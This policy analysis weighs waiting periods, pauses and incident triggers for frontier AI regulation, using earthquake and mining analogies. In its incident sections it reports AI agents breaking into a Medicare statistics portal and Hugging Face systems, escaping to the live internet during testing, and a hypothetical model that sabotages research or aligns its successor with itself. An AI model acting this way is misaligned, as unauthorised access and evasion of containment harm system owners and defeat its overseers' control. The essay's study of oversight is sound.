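In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives four options for US regulation. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The pause could begin without an incident and has no set length. It is a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

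This is nearly the opposite of an observation period. It stops companies from moving to more capable models but lets them sell their existing ones to more customers and for new purposes. It therefore limits step hazard, as defined earlier, but allows state hazard to grow. The AI Futures Project acknowledges two other weaknesses: companies might generate training data during the pause to use afterward, and their engineers would continue to make existing models cheaper to run.

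Another of its options sets a minimum interval, perhaps nine months, between the end of a model's training and its first use in AI research and development. A company could start selling a model the day after finishing it on 1 March, but could not use it to help build successors until 1 December. If the company finished a new model every three months, the newest one it could use for research would always be three models behind its latest. The public would get each model before the company used it for AI research, which is the opposite of what companies usually do now. The AI Futures Project also thinks the rule would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals.

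The rule has practical difficulties. Auditors would have to inspect a model's activity and decide whether it counted as AI research. The proposal would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. The rule would also have to define when training is finished, since developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run.

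As a way to learn from failures, however, this wait has one main weakness, which is that an incident doesn't restart it. If a model broke into another company's systems in its eighth month, it could still start work on its successor in the ninth. The waits for new models that annawang and Amodei have suggested have the same weakness. A regulator could turn any of these waits into an observation period by requiring it to restart after a serious incident. For a model caught trying to align its successor with itself, the AI Futures Project prefers withdrawing the model until good safeguards are in place, rather than for a set number of months.

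*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes one schedule for the whole industry. Companies register their plans in advance, including how they expect a model to behave and what would make them halt the training run. On 1 January, the regulator raises the maximum size for training runs. It treats all models submitted by 30 June as arriving at the same time and takes later ones in order. It then tests them for six months, partly with secret evaluations, and gives competitors limited access to try to demonstrate faults. Models that pass may go on sale on 31 December, and safety researchers then have a year to study them. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does.

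The shared date removes much of the incentive to work fast. A company that finishes on 31 January waits eleven months and one that finishes on 30 June waits six, but both may start selling on the same day. The plan also guarantees some time for study between each size of model and the next, even if no model causes problems. But if an approved model caused a serious incident, the plan would not add time for study or change the calendar. The regulator would have no power over how people used approved models, and models two or three generations old would not be subject to any oversight.

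The plan also would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which involved models in internal testing. One problem it lists is that it doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. Commenters on the post worry that a company might discover a method that does existing tasks with 10 to 100 times less computing power and use the result internally without ever submitting it for approval. The author replies that regulators can measure computing power and run set evaluations, but that he would not trust them to recognise a new algorithmic advance.

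### When the deadline is a ceiling

A time limit on a review can have the opposite effect from an observation period, even if both last 90 days. For example, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, but would still decide whether to deploy. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty.

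Let E be the number of days the evaluation takes and D the number in the law. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer waits

min(E, D),

whichever is shorter, so D is a ceiling on the delay. Under an observation period that requires both a date and a finding, the developer waits

max(E, D),

whichever is longer, and D is a floor. If D is 90 and the evaluation takes 40 days, OpenAI's rule allows release on day 40 and the observation period on day 90. If the evaluation takes 150 days, the dates are day 90 and day 150.

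A fixed observation period lasts D days, however long the evaluation takes. If D is 90 and the evaluation takes 150 days, the rule allows release on day 90 with the evaluation unfinished, as OpenAI's does. A fixed period therefore makes the wait longer than a ceiling would only when the evaluation finishes before day D.

The two designs give developers different incentives. With a ceiling, a developer loses nothing if the evaluator is slow, and might gain from answering its questions late. With a floor and a required finding, the developer has a reason to help the evaluator finish by day 90, but a slow or hostile evaluator could delay the product indefinitely. OpenAI presents its deadline as a way to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing models in small steps and learning from their use.

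The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the proposal binds developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. It says a House draft bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, but it expects the agency to be short mainly of experts, who can earn more in industry. It suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would lengthen the maximum wait without setting a minimum, since a model that was evaluated quickly could still be released early. As the institute describes it, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal goes further by letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, so a block would depend on the test results rather than on a number of days.

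### A month in which deployment continues

Safety plans can also allow an interval in which the developer knows about a danger but keeps the system in use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), testers continue to attack a hypothetical developer's safeguards after release. If their results predict that risk will exceed a set threshold, the developer has a one-month "grace period" to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

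The argument that a month is short enough rests on how long misuse takes. Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D here is the damage from one success, f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t) because users must spend part of their time getting around them. The model counts only attempts of more than two weeks by novices, people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000.

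They then simulate a sudden failure. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and then someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats every safeguard. Risk takes time to rise because novices partway through an attempt still need to finish it. In the example simulation, risk crosses the threshold after three months, so a one-month response leaves two months to spare.

The paper acknowledges that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's settings. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try it or when, which seems doubtful for a method that works on everything and spreads online. The paper says a month would be too slow for harms that take only days, and it leaves fast-moving threats as an open question. The agents in the July 2026 breach were in Hugging Face's production systems for about two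 days, so the paper's argument could not justify a month's grace for autonomous agents.

A grace period limits how long people may remain exposed to a known danger. It can run alongside an observation period, which limits how soon a developer may expose more people. The example safety case does not stop the developer from signing up new customers during the month of repairs. A freeze on expansion would let existing users keep their service while preventing new sales from increasing the number of people who could exploit the jailbreak.

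### The texts compared

| Text | Status | What starts the clock | Whom it binds | Length | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: reporting | Law; high-risk requirements start in December 2027 | Awareness of a serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | The report is due; deployment may continue throughout |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: limit on altering the system | Law, as above | The report of a serious incident | The same providers | Until they inform the authorities | Investigators may alter the system |
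| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a law | A serious incident, then its resolution | Companies that sign | 2 to 15 days; final report within 60 days of resolution | A report is due |
| SB 53 and RAISE | State laws; RAISE from January 2027 | A reportable safety incident | Frontier developers | 72 hours under RAISE | A report is due |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal (bill) | A critical safety incident, including some without harm | Frontier developers | 72 hours | A report is due |
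| O'Brien and colleagues: moratorium on redeployment | Proposal, 2023 | An incident or a danger found after release | The model's developer | Open | The model returns if an independent review approves |
| annawang: wait before internal use | Proposal | Filing a fingerprint of a new model's weights | The developer | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Internal use may begin |
| AI Futures Project: temporary pause | Proposal | A government order | Frontier developers | Open | Training resumes under other rules |
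| AI Futures Project: older models for AI research | Proposal | The end of a model's training | Frontier developers | About nine months | The model may help with AI research |
| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | Proposal | 1 January each year | Companies training the largest models | Until 31 December | Approved models go on sale; if none passes, the next size increase waits |
| OpenAI: pre-release review | Proposal by a company | The start of a review | CAISI, which must finish in time | A deadline for Congress to set | The developer may deploy, even if the review is unfinished |
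| Clymer and colleagues: grace period | Proposal (worked example) | A forecast that risk will exceed the threshold | The developer | One month | Safeguards must be working again, or the developer restricts access |
| Early safety policies surveyed by METR | Company policy | Safeguards too weak for the risk | The company itself | Open | Work resumes when safeguards are sufficient |

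## What starts the clock

A developer has to be able to tell, on any given day, whether an observation period has begun. This requires a definition of the triggering event and a rule for dating it. Lawmakers have worked on both for incident reports, where a false alarm means filling out a form and using some staff time. A false alarm is far more disruptive if it starts a 90-day freeze, so a definition that works for reporting may be too broad for starting an observation period.

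### Harm, near misses and loss of control

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It divides definitions of an AI incident into two groups. Damage-centred definitions count only proven harm to health, property or rights, while concern-centred definitions also include near misses and hazards. For a mandatory wait, it helps to have a separate category for loss of control during testing, in which the system gets past limits its developer set, whether or not it could have damaged anything.

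Near misses are common enough to be worth reporting, but too common for each one to trigger an automatic freeze. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. At that rate, a developer with one harmful incident every ten years would have a near miss about every 12 days, and a 90-day freeze that restarted each time would never end. A near-miss trigger therefore also needs a severity threshold, based on factors such as how bad the harm would have been and how many safeguards were still working.

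Three cases show where the definitions differ.

The first case is a harmless escape during testing or training, like the OpenAI agent's on 20 September. Under a harm definition, no observation period begins. Under a near-miss definition, the developer and the regulator argue about what might have happened. The developer says the agent was only looking for an answer, and the regulator replies that the same gap in the network controls could have let out an agent with a more harmful task. A loss-of-control definition avoids this argument and starts the observation period, because the agent reached the live internet when it was supposed to stay off it.

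That definition can also be too broad. In September, OpenAI set agents against its own defences. If every successful break-out had started a new 90-day observation period, the company would have had a strong reason not to look for weaknesses. A sensible rule would exempt tests that try to break containment, provided the agents don't touch anyone else's systems.

Slow harm spread over many users is harder to detect. Suppose the 200 firms in the earlier example run their agent a combined 10,000 times a day, and each run overcharges a customer by 40 pence. The losses grow by £4,000 a day and reach £100,000 on the 25th day, an average of £500 for each firm's customers. Neither a near-miss nor a loss-of-control trigger applies, and a harm trigger applies only if the rule adds up losses across firms, which requires somebody to collect the figures. The date is also awkward, because the harm began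 on the first day but the trigger was not met until the 25th.

When several systems cause a failure together, it is hard to decide which to freeze. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to each other, without any agreement between the sellers. The paper criticises the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes one event. A harm definition would cover the higher prices, but each seller could show that its own software worked as designed. Freezing every system involved would punish firms that contributed little. A regulator could instead freeze the interaction, for example by barring the programs from reacting to one another's prices for 90 days.

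Because no single definition covers all three cases, a workable rule would start the clock after any of these events: loss of control outside a planned exercise, cumulative harm above a stated level, or a near miss that could have been catastrophic. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems in other industries rely on lists of incident types, outcomes, system behaviour or breaches of procedure, and they consider it unclear which approach suits AI.

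### The Medicare portal and three possible start dates

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

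The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's security team reviewed old runs, and by 12 August it had recorded the Australian breach. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

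A 90-day observation period could have started on any of three dates:

| What starts the clock | Date in Australia | End of the 90 days | Days left on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 19 June | 17 September | 7 |
| The developer's discovery | 12 August at the latest | 10 November | 61 |
| The report to the government | 10 September | 9 December | 90 |

Starting the clock at the event fits the idea that danger might be highest soon afterwards, but 83 of the 90 days would have passed before anyone in the Australian government had a chance to read about it. The period would have ended on the day Services Australia first briefed the minister's senior advisers. Starting at the event would also have rewarded developers for delaying their reports, since each day of delay shortens outside scrutiny by a day.

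A clock that starts at discovery gives the developer a different bad incentive, which is not to look for incidents. OpenAI learned of the breach only because it reviewed what it described as billions of runs. The Australian systems had not detected anything, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. A less thorough company might never have found the breach.

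Starting the clock at the report guarantees 90 days in which outsiders know what to watch for. But here it also leaves 29 days before the report in which the developer knows about the failure and may still sign up customers.

Lawmakers could close the gap by starting the ban on expansion at discovery and ending it 90 days after the authorities receive a report. In the Medicare case, the ban would have lasted 119 days, from 12 August to 9 December. Each day a developer delayed its report would add a day to the ban. To limit deliberate failures to look for breaches, the rule could date discovery from when a competent review of the logs would have found the breach, and require developers to keep those logs. It would also have to name the office that receives reports, so that an email nobody read could not start the 90 days.

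The rule also needs a baseline for "expanded". If a developer doubled its customers between June and September, a freeze at the September level would protect growth that occurred while nobody outside knew about the event. Using the level on the day of the event would require the developer to shrink its service, which goes beyond a freeze. For an internal model like this one, the baseline would be how many runs it performs and which systems it can reach. OpenAI reported in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access occurred within internal training and evaluation, so a rule covering only public products would not have applied.

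A harm threshold might have missed the breach. Services Australia initially rated its impact "low", and a briefing for the minister repeated that rating. Within days, Albanese described the government's "extreme concern". The unauthorised access would have been a clearer trigger than either judgement of its seriousness.

OpenAI has since accepted part of the argument for early notice. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That is a much smaller commitment than accepting a freeze after each report.

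### A capability trigger on real releases

A capability jump harms no one and breaks no system, so the rule has to define it with a measurement. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each language model. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that GPT-4 led it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for a third as long.

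Suppose a 90-day observation period begins whenever a new model beats the previous record by at least 3 points. Based on Epoch's values up to September 2026, two models since GPT-4 would have met that threshold: o1-preview and o1, which OpenAI released within about three months of each other in late 2024. A 2-point threshold would raise the number to about eight.

Whether a company has to wait depends heavily on small differences in score. In an Epoch AI table that tracks the frontier, o1 scores 142.67, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.63 and OpenAI's o3 147.06. Under a 2-point rule, Google could have expanded at once because Gemini gained only 1.96 points. OpenAI would have waited 90 days because o3, two weeks later, gained 2.43. Another Epoch table puts Gemini's gain at about 2.2 points, which would have made Google wait too.

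This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. It also warns that developers may selectively report flattering results, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The 90 percent uncertainty ranges for these early reasoning models are about 3 to 5 points wide, at least as large as the jumps the rule would have to detect. A regulator could settle which models have to wait by choosing one version of the index in advance and naming who runs the tests, but this would not make the measurement more precise.

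Comparing each model with the last record has a further weakness. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch's trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, and seven weeks at that rate is

14 × 7/52 ≈ 1.9 points.

So the frontier can rise 14 points in a year through steps that are each under a 3-point threshold. AI systems would be much more capable by the end of that year, but no observation period would have begun.

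A cumulative trigger would avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the last model to complete an observation period. But at 14 points a year, the frontier gains 3 points in about 78 days. If developers kept training during the wait, the next jump would arrive before the 90 days ended, and some model would always be under observation. A 7-point threshold would start a period about every six months.

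A general index may also miss a dangerous gain in a single ability. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026 over concerns about hacking, and a large gain in hacking alone might barely change an average over many subjects. Separate thresholds for hacking, biology and AI research would track the danger more closely, though each would need its own tests and its own argument for where to set it.

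### Gains without a new model

If a rule applies only when a developer releases a new model, even a precise threshold will miss capability gains that occur between releases. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from training the underlying model. They distinguish gains from more computation at the time of use, better surrounding software, and access to special assets such as classified data.

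More computation lets a model try several approaches or reason for longer before it answers. Goemans and colleagues cite work in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models such as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it combine and improve many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A rule based on a score at release would rely on a test run with one amount of computation, while a customer could choose another.

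Surrounding software, often called scaffolding, gives the model tools, divides up its work and feeds results back to it. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Scaffolding costs little compared with training, and once somebody publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. In the earlier example, a consultant could connect the freight agent to a debugger at one of the 200 firms, and the developer might not know about it because it had released nothing itself.

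Restricted assets raise the same problem for a smaller group. An intelligence agency could connect a model to undisclosed software flaws that outside testers are not allowed to see. The developer could not measure the resulting jump in capability, and the agency might be unwilling to report it.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do, so a 90-day wait for every new tool would be unreasonable. A regulator could instead require developers to retest their strongest systems every few months, using the best available tools and a stated budget, and start the clock if the result passed a threshold. Developers increasingly ask a similar question about what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Retesting would still miss private scaffolds, and a model that keeps learning in use could cross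 the threshold between tests.

A release trigger also misses models that are never released. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, discusses a METR report on AI research at the company. The early version that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the version the public received. METR also estimated, for a later internal model, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If the worry is AI that helps build its successors, the clock would have to start when a model passes a threshold inside the company, which only the company is well placed to observe.

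### The incentive to hide the trigger

Developers control much of the evidence that would trigger their own observation period. A costly automatic freeze gives them a reason to keep incidents quiet, describe escapes as planned tests, and avoid tests that might reveal a jump. It could also lead them to split one large release into smaller ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and together they raised the record on Epoch's index by about 3.4 points, in two steps of less than 3 points each. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to stay under a threshold, but the example shows how easily a company could. A rule should therefore add up the gains from all of a developer's releases over a period of months.

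A simple calculation shows how large the penalty for concealment has to be. Suppose a 90-day wait would cost a developer $100 million, and outsiders would discover a hidden incident with probability q. If the developer reports, it pays 100. If it hides the incident, it pays on average q × (100 + P), where P is the penalty in millions, since a developer that regulators catch must serve the wait as well. Reporting is cheaper only when

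P > 100 × (1 − q)/q.

The penalty must exceed $300 million if the chance of discovery is one in four, and $1.9 billion if it is one in twenty. The lower chance may be more realistic for some AI incidents. Australia's systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice until Anthropic told them.

A shorter wait for developers that report promptly reduces the penalty required. If they serve 30 days at a third of the cost, and the chance of discovery is one in four, the required penalty falls from $300 million to about $33 million. But this gives up 60 days of observation that presumably served a purpose. Lawmakers could instead keep the full wait and reward prompt reporters in other ways, such as a narrower freeze or protection from fines.

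Raising the chance of discovery helps too. An employee who knows of a concealed escape raises that chance more than a slightly larger fine would. The Future Society recommends protecting employees who report dangers before any harm occurs, and voiding confidentiality agreements when companies use them to block such reports. Outside auditors with access to the logs would also make discovery more likely.

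American aviation has a voluntary system of protected reporting, in which pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975. The American rail regulator copied the design, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, given how strongly they compete. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity.

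An automatic wait also conflicts with protected reporting. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that people should be able to report their own near misses without punishment, but a 90-day freeze punishes a developer even if the law doesn't call it a penalty. They also find that systems seldom serve both learning and accountability. This is a reason to send less serious near misses to a body that cannot start a wait, and severe incidents to a regulator that can.

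The evidence supports mandatory reporting of severe incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Lee Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommend combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws, which found that requiring reports to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent.

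The same study shows how companies use gaps in a definition. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Data-breach complaints fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole. In another of Wei and Heim's cases, car manufacturers told the American road safety regulator that faults did not exist or had nothing to do with safety, and one of them later recalled cars for that same fault. These companies were avoiding disclosure and recalls, and an AI developer facing a 90-day freeze on its main product would have at least as much reason to argue over words like "escape" and "control".

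### Circuit breakers and the rush before a halt

Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which stop trading for a set time after prices move by a set percentage. The Future Society cites these halts as evidence that automatic safeguards can prevent cascading harm, and recommends similar ones for AI. Not all economists agree, because halts may have a "magnet effect", in which traders who see one approaching hurry to sell before it and push prices towards the trigger.

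China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both levels on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

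After each 15-minute halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next morning, and on both days prices fell that far within minutes of the restart. This is consistent with a magnet effect but doesn't prove one. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, and Chinese shares kept falling later in January without the rule.

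Studies with more data have produced conflicting results. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) used five-minute returns from Taiwan's stock exchange, where a share could move by at most 7 percent in a day. It found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) did not find this pattern in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting minutes, so traders had less to fear from reaching it. The difference suggests that how much traders stand to lose from a halt matters as well as the existence of a threshold, although the two markets differed in other ways.

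An AI developer has more to lose from a 90-day observation period than a trader has from a 15-minute trading halt, so a developer that can see the trigger coming may well rush to expand use before it. Developers usually can't foresee an incident, but they can foresee crossing a capability threshold because they test their models during training. A developer that expected to cross the threshold in April could sign up hospitals in March, and a freeze at the level of use on the trigger date would then protect those contracts. Basing the permitted level on average use over the previous six months would remove most of the gain from rushing.

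## The argument that danger is greatest soon after an event

A fixed wait is easiest to defend if danger rises sharply when something goes wrong and then fades. On this view, the hospitals in the earlier example should avoid the agent until 30 May for the same reason that residents stay out of a cracked building after an earthquake.

The argument depends on four premises: the hazard rate is higher after the event than before it, the rate then falls, it falls as calendar time passes and not only as people use the system, and someone knows how fast it falls well enough to set a number of days. Scientists have good evidence for all four in the case of earthquakes, but each needs to be tested separately for AI.

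### The aftershock formula

The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori described the decline of aftershocks in 1894. The modern version of his law is

rate = K/(t + c)^p,

where t is the time since the main shock. K sets how many aftershocks there are, c is a short offset that keeps the rate finite at the start, and p sets how fast the rate falls. When p is close to 1, the rate is roughly proportional to 1/t. Gallagher, Reasenberg and Poland (1999), in *Earthquake Aftershocks*, give the practical meaning: on average, the second day brings about half as many aftershocks as the first, and the tenth day about a tenth.

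Suppose AI incidents followed such a curve, with p = 1 and c = 1 day, and a regulator cared about the first year. The expected number of further incidents by day T is K × ln(T + 1), so a wait of T days outlasts this share of the year's total:

ln(T + 1)/ln(366).

A 30-day wait would cover 3.43/5.90, or about 58 percent, of the year's incidents, and a 90-day wait would cover about 76 percent. If the hazard were constant, the same waits would cover only 8 percent (30/365) and 25 percent (90/365). These figures are illustrations, not estimates for AI, because the values of p and c don't come from AI data.

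Under the declining curve, most of the benefit of waiting comes early, because 58 percent of the year's incidents occur in the first 30 days and only another 18 percent in the next 60. By day 90 the daily rate has fallen to 1/91 of its starting level, although nearly a quarter of the year's incidents are still to come, spread over the remaining nine months. Under a constant hazard, a customer who starts on day 91 faces the same daily danger as one who started on day 1.

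### Waits after earthquakes and in mines

Gallagher and colleagues turned the curve into a table of waiting times for emergency entry into buildings that inspectors have marked unsafe but consider stable. After a shock of magnitude 6.5 or more, the recommended wait is one day for someone who needs two hours inside, three days for eight hours, and eight days for 24 hours. After a shock below magnitude 6, the waits are one, one and two days. The wait therefore depends on how severe the event was and how long the person plans to be exposed. None of the fixed AI waits described earlier varies with either factor.

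These numbers depend on both the aftershock curve and a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Gallagher and colleagues set the limit at a 0.4 percent chance of an aftershock strong and close enough to cause injury. They took that figure from firefighting, where American crews suffered about 40 injuries per 1,000 building fires, or 0.4 percent per firefighter per fire if a crew has ten members. They call the comparison informal and warn readers not to use the table as a rigid rule. A large aftershock can also come late. One of magnitude 5.4 struck six months after California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake.

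The table does not apply to unstable buildings. After Loma Prieta, one damaged residential building began to lean, kept leaning further under its own weight, and collapsed within 48 hours. Waiting does not make such a building safer to enter. An AI agent that still has its faulty database permission is more like the leaning building than a stable one.

Even after earthquakes, officials don't normally calculate how long to wait before letting people back into buildings. Hulsey, Galvis and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated collapse risk based on decaying aftershock hazard and damaged building fragilities*, note that these decisions are typically based on visible damage and don't explicitly account for the increased danger from aftershocks. Officials who do calculate a wait can improve the estimate as the aftershock sequence unfolds. Hardebeck and Poulos (2026), in *Estimating Aftershock Risk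 for Entry into Earthquake-Damaged Buildings*, find that using live aftershock forecasts leaves much less uncertainty than relying on the size of the main shock alone.

Deep mines face the same problem over hours instead of days. A blast or a large tremor sets off a swarm of smaller tremors, and managers keep crews out until the swarm subsides. Vallejos and McKinnon (2010), in *Temporal evolution of aftershock sequences for re-entry protocol development*, fitted Omori's law to 340 such sequences from nine sites in Ontario. The steady decline had begun within an hour in 98 percent of them, but its speed varied widely. The exponent p, which is higher when tremors decline faster, was between 0.4 and 1.6 in 95 percent of the sequences.

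That variation matters to anyone setting a number of days in a rule. The table below applies the Ontario range to the earlier illustration, with c still at one day and a horizon of one year.

| Assumption | Share of the year's incidents outlasted by 30 days | By 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8% | 25% |
| Slow decline, p = 0.4 | 20% | 42% |
| p = 1 | 58% | 76% |
| Fast decline, p = 1.6 | 90% | 96% |

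To outlast the same 76 percent of incidents, a regulator would need to wait about 9 days if p were 1.6 and about 236 days if p were 0.4. If the regulator counts incidents over ten years instead of one, a 90-day wait with p = 1 outlasts 55 percent of them. Vallejos and McKinnon make a similar objection to a rule that lets miners return once 90 percent of the tremors have occurred. They say that managers can apply the rule only in hindsight, that the answer depends on the period they count over, and that the 90 percent is arbitrary.

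Tierney and Morkel (2017), in *The optimisation and comparison of re-entry assessment methodologies*, compared fixed waits before crews re-enter a mine with waits based on sensor readings, using data on 1,604 seismic swarms from three mines in Australia and Canada. One rule let crews return when the seismic energy released over a moving time window fell below a set level. It shortened the average exclusion by 3.7 to 11.6 hours compared with a fixed wait, with the same number of large tremors occurring while crews were kept out. A more elaborate method, which Vallejos and McKinnon had developed from Omori's law, did worse than the fixed wait in eight of twelve comparisons.

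Live readings can also make an area seem safe when it isn't. In one of Vallejos and McKinnon's cases, from June 2007, a magnitude 2.0 tremor did no damage, and after 16.2 hours seismic activity had returned to its background level, the formal point for re-entry. Activity then increased again and led to a magnitude 2.2 rockburst, a violent failure of the rock. Vallejos and McKinnon point out that the decline had been slow for that site, which might have justified keeping the crews out longer.

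Few mines had worked out their waiting times this carefully. In an earlier survey by the same two researchers, which Tierney and Morkel summarise, 89 percent of the 18 mines had developed their rules in-house from local experience. Some had fixed waiting times that reflected how comfortable crews felt about going back.

### Whether an AI incident raises the hazard

An earthquake shifts stress onto nearby faults, causing some of the shocks that follow. An AI incident could similarly cause further incidents. Publicity about a break-in shows attackers where to look. Hurried engineers may install a patch that breaks something else. An agent may leave behind passwords or files that somebody can use later. But an incident can also lower the hazard, because staff watch more closely and suspend risky jobs, as they did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

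An incident often changes only what people know. Suppose that before 1 March the developer thought it equally likely that the freight agent fails once in 300,000 runs or once in 3 million. The deletion of the dispatch records is about ten times as likely at the higher failure rate, so the developer should now be about 91 percent sure of the higher rate, even though the agent is no more dangerous than it was in February.

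If the agent then makes 10,000 runs a day for 90 days without another failure, that 91 percent falls to about 40 percent. If it is switched off for 90 days, the figure stays at 91 percent, because the estimate declines only if somebody keeps using the system. So a reasonable person's estimate of the danger can jump after an incident and then decline, as the argument for waiting predicts, even though the danger itself has not changed.

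Some hazards start low and increase over time. In the misuse simulation by Clymer and colleagues described earlier, the risk crosses the threshold three months after someone finds a universal jailbreak. If the developer did nothing about the jailbreak, a 90-day wait that began with its discovery would end at about the time the risk became unacceptable.

The danger from a capability jump may also grow after a model's release, because new tools and extra computation can keep adding to its abilities. A model released in January could therefore be more dangerous in June, and its first 90 days might be its safest.

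### Calendar time or use

The main difficulty for the argument is that most software faults stay as they are until somebody runs or repairs the software, whereas rock in a mine settles even when nobody is there.

Suppose ten hospitals each plan to run the agent 50 times a day, and the fault occurs once in 300,000 runs. In their first 90 days they will make 45,000 runs, and the chance that the fault occurs at least once is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 percent. That chance is the same whether they start on 1 April or 30 May, so waiting would delay any failure without making it less likely.

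If a developer's records show fewer failures each week, that is weak evidence that the danger is falling, because failures can become rarer in ways that would not help a new customer.

One possibility is that the faulty cases have dropped out. Imagine that 20 of the 200 firms have set up their databases in a way that confuses the agent, and that each of them has a 5 percent chance of a failure every day. For the other 180 firms the chance is 0.1 percent. Any firm that suffers a failure stops using the agent. On the first day, the expected number of failures is

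20 × 0.05 + 180 × 0.001 = 1.18.

After 90 days almost all of the badly configured firms have left, and the expected number of failures has fallen by 85 percent, to about 0.17 a day. Nobody has improved the agent, and no remaining firm is safer than it was in March. If all 200 firms had instead switched the agent off for the 90 days, they would have restarted at 1.18 failures a day. If hospitals set up their databases as the firms did, one in ten of them will have the same problem on its first day.

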